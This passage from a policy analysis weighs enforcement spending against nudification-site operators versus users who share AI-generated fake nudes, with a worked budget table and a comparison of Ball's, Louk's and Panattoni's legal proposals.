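The displacement rate above which user cases become the better choice also depends on how quickly the operator's customers move and how likely the operator action is to succeed. If customers move at once, with no three-month interruption, the threshold is 58 percent. If they take three months to move but only half of such actions succeed, it is 22 percent. A planner should therefore estimate both factors as carefully as the displacement rate.

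The least certain number is how many pictures each user case deters. A case that only one school hears about cannot prevent 1,000 shared pictures unless its pupils would have shared that many. A well-publicised conviction might prevent that many, but the Korean crackdown shows how hard it is to separate deterrence from changes in reporting. An agency could get a better estimate by publicising its cases only in randomly chosen regions, then comparing requests to remove pictures there with those elsewhere.

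### Moving money until the last dollar does equal good

The option that prevents more harm with the first million dollars may not prevent more with the next million. An agency should therefore move money between uses until the last dollar spent on each prevents the same amount of harm. If the last dollar spent on user cases prevents more harm than the last dollar spent on operators, the agency can prevent more harm by moving a dollar from operators to user cases.

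Returns usually fall as spending grows. Suppose that the agency acts against the replacement sites every three months, at $1 million each time, and that 60 percent of the image production it stops moves to other sites three months later. The second action then has 600,000 images a month left to stop. By the end of the year, that action has prevented 3.24 million images, or 32,400 shared pictures, about half as many as the first. Suppose also that each further batch of 50 user cases prevents half as many pictures as the last, because news of another conviction surprises fewer people.

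| Shared pictures prevented by | Actions against operators | Batches of 50 user cases |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | 66,000 | 50,000 |
| Second $1 million | 32,400 | 25,000 |
| Third $1 million | 15,120 | 12,500 |
| Fourth $1 million | 6,480 | 6,250 |

With $4 million, the agency does best to spend $2 million on operators and $2 million on users, even though the operator action is better in every row of the table. This split prevents 173,400 shared pictures, compared with 120,000 if all the money went to operators and 93,750 if it all went to users.

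These totals count some pictures twice, since closing a site and deterring a customer may each prevent the same picture. The two uses can also strengthen each other. If police warn a site's customers when they close it, fewer may look for another site, which would lower the displacement rate for the operator action.

### Whether the law should concentrate on users or companies

Ball (2024), in *The Deepfake Challenge*, advises American states to punish people who distribute fakes with provable malicious intent, and to leave toolmakers alone. He argues that a law against a demonstrated harm is easier to enforce than one that requires companies to prevent it. His main example of a preventive law is a failed California bill that would have required watermarks on all AI-generated content. He points out that users can remove watermarks, and that the bill would have burdened small open-source projects,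 some run by a single graduate student.

That is a good argument against requiring companies to do what technology cannot yet do reliably, but it does not apply to ordering a host to drop a named nudification site, which requires no new technology. Ball also objects to a Tennessee law on tools whose primary purpose is to copy someone's likeness without permission, because he thinks a model's purpose is hard to determine. That may be true of a general image model, but it is not true of a site that advertises undressing people.

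Louk gives priority to enforcement by governments and platforms. He is mainly comparing it with lawsuits by victims, not prosecutions of users. Even if a victim manages to sue the classmate who made her picture, the site keeps running, so he wants public enforcement to "support and complement" such suits. He also wants hosts and registrars to enforce their own terms of service, which often already prohibit such imagery.

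The two positions partly overlap. Ball accepts that the largest platforms should have to remove malicious fakes when victims ask, perhaps within ten business days, and would protect complying platforms from liability. Louk supports laws that let victims sue the people who made the pictures. They disagree over what to do when nobody can find those people. Ball's approach then leaves the victim with little beyond removal of the picture. Louk's still allows the government to act against the site, but that achieves little if the site's customers move elsewhere within days.

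Duties on companies also depend on rules about what users may do. It makes little sense to require a host to drop a customer for helping people do something lawful. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, suggests that someone who deliberately runs a service for making fake nudes could be liable as an accomplice in its users' crimes, but only if the users commit one. She notes that merely creating an image is rarely a crime in the EU unless it shows child abuse. The EU's new ban covers the tools directly, so it does not depend on users committing a crime. It still has to define which pictures are forbidden, and it does so based on whether the person shown consented.

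Ball would not make creation alone a crime, because he fears such a law would be too broad. Under his rule, a man who makes fakes of his coworkers and keeps them to himself commits no offence, so a site that serves only such men is not an accomplice to one. A legislature that wants to close the site as an accomplice therefore has to make creation unlawful, even if it expects few prosecutions for it.

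Duties on companies do little about someone who runs an open-weight model on his own computer. A platform can remove what he posts, but only direct action against him, such as a warning, an arrest or a lawsuit, can give him a reason to stop. If action against operators works well enough to push more offenders onto their own computers, the next dollar spent on finding users becomes more valuable, and the agency should shift money to that work.
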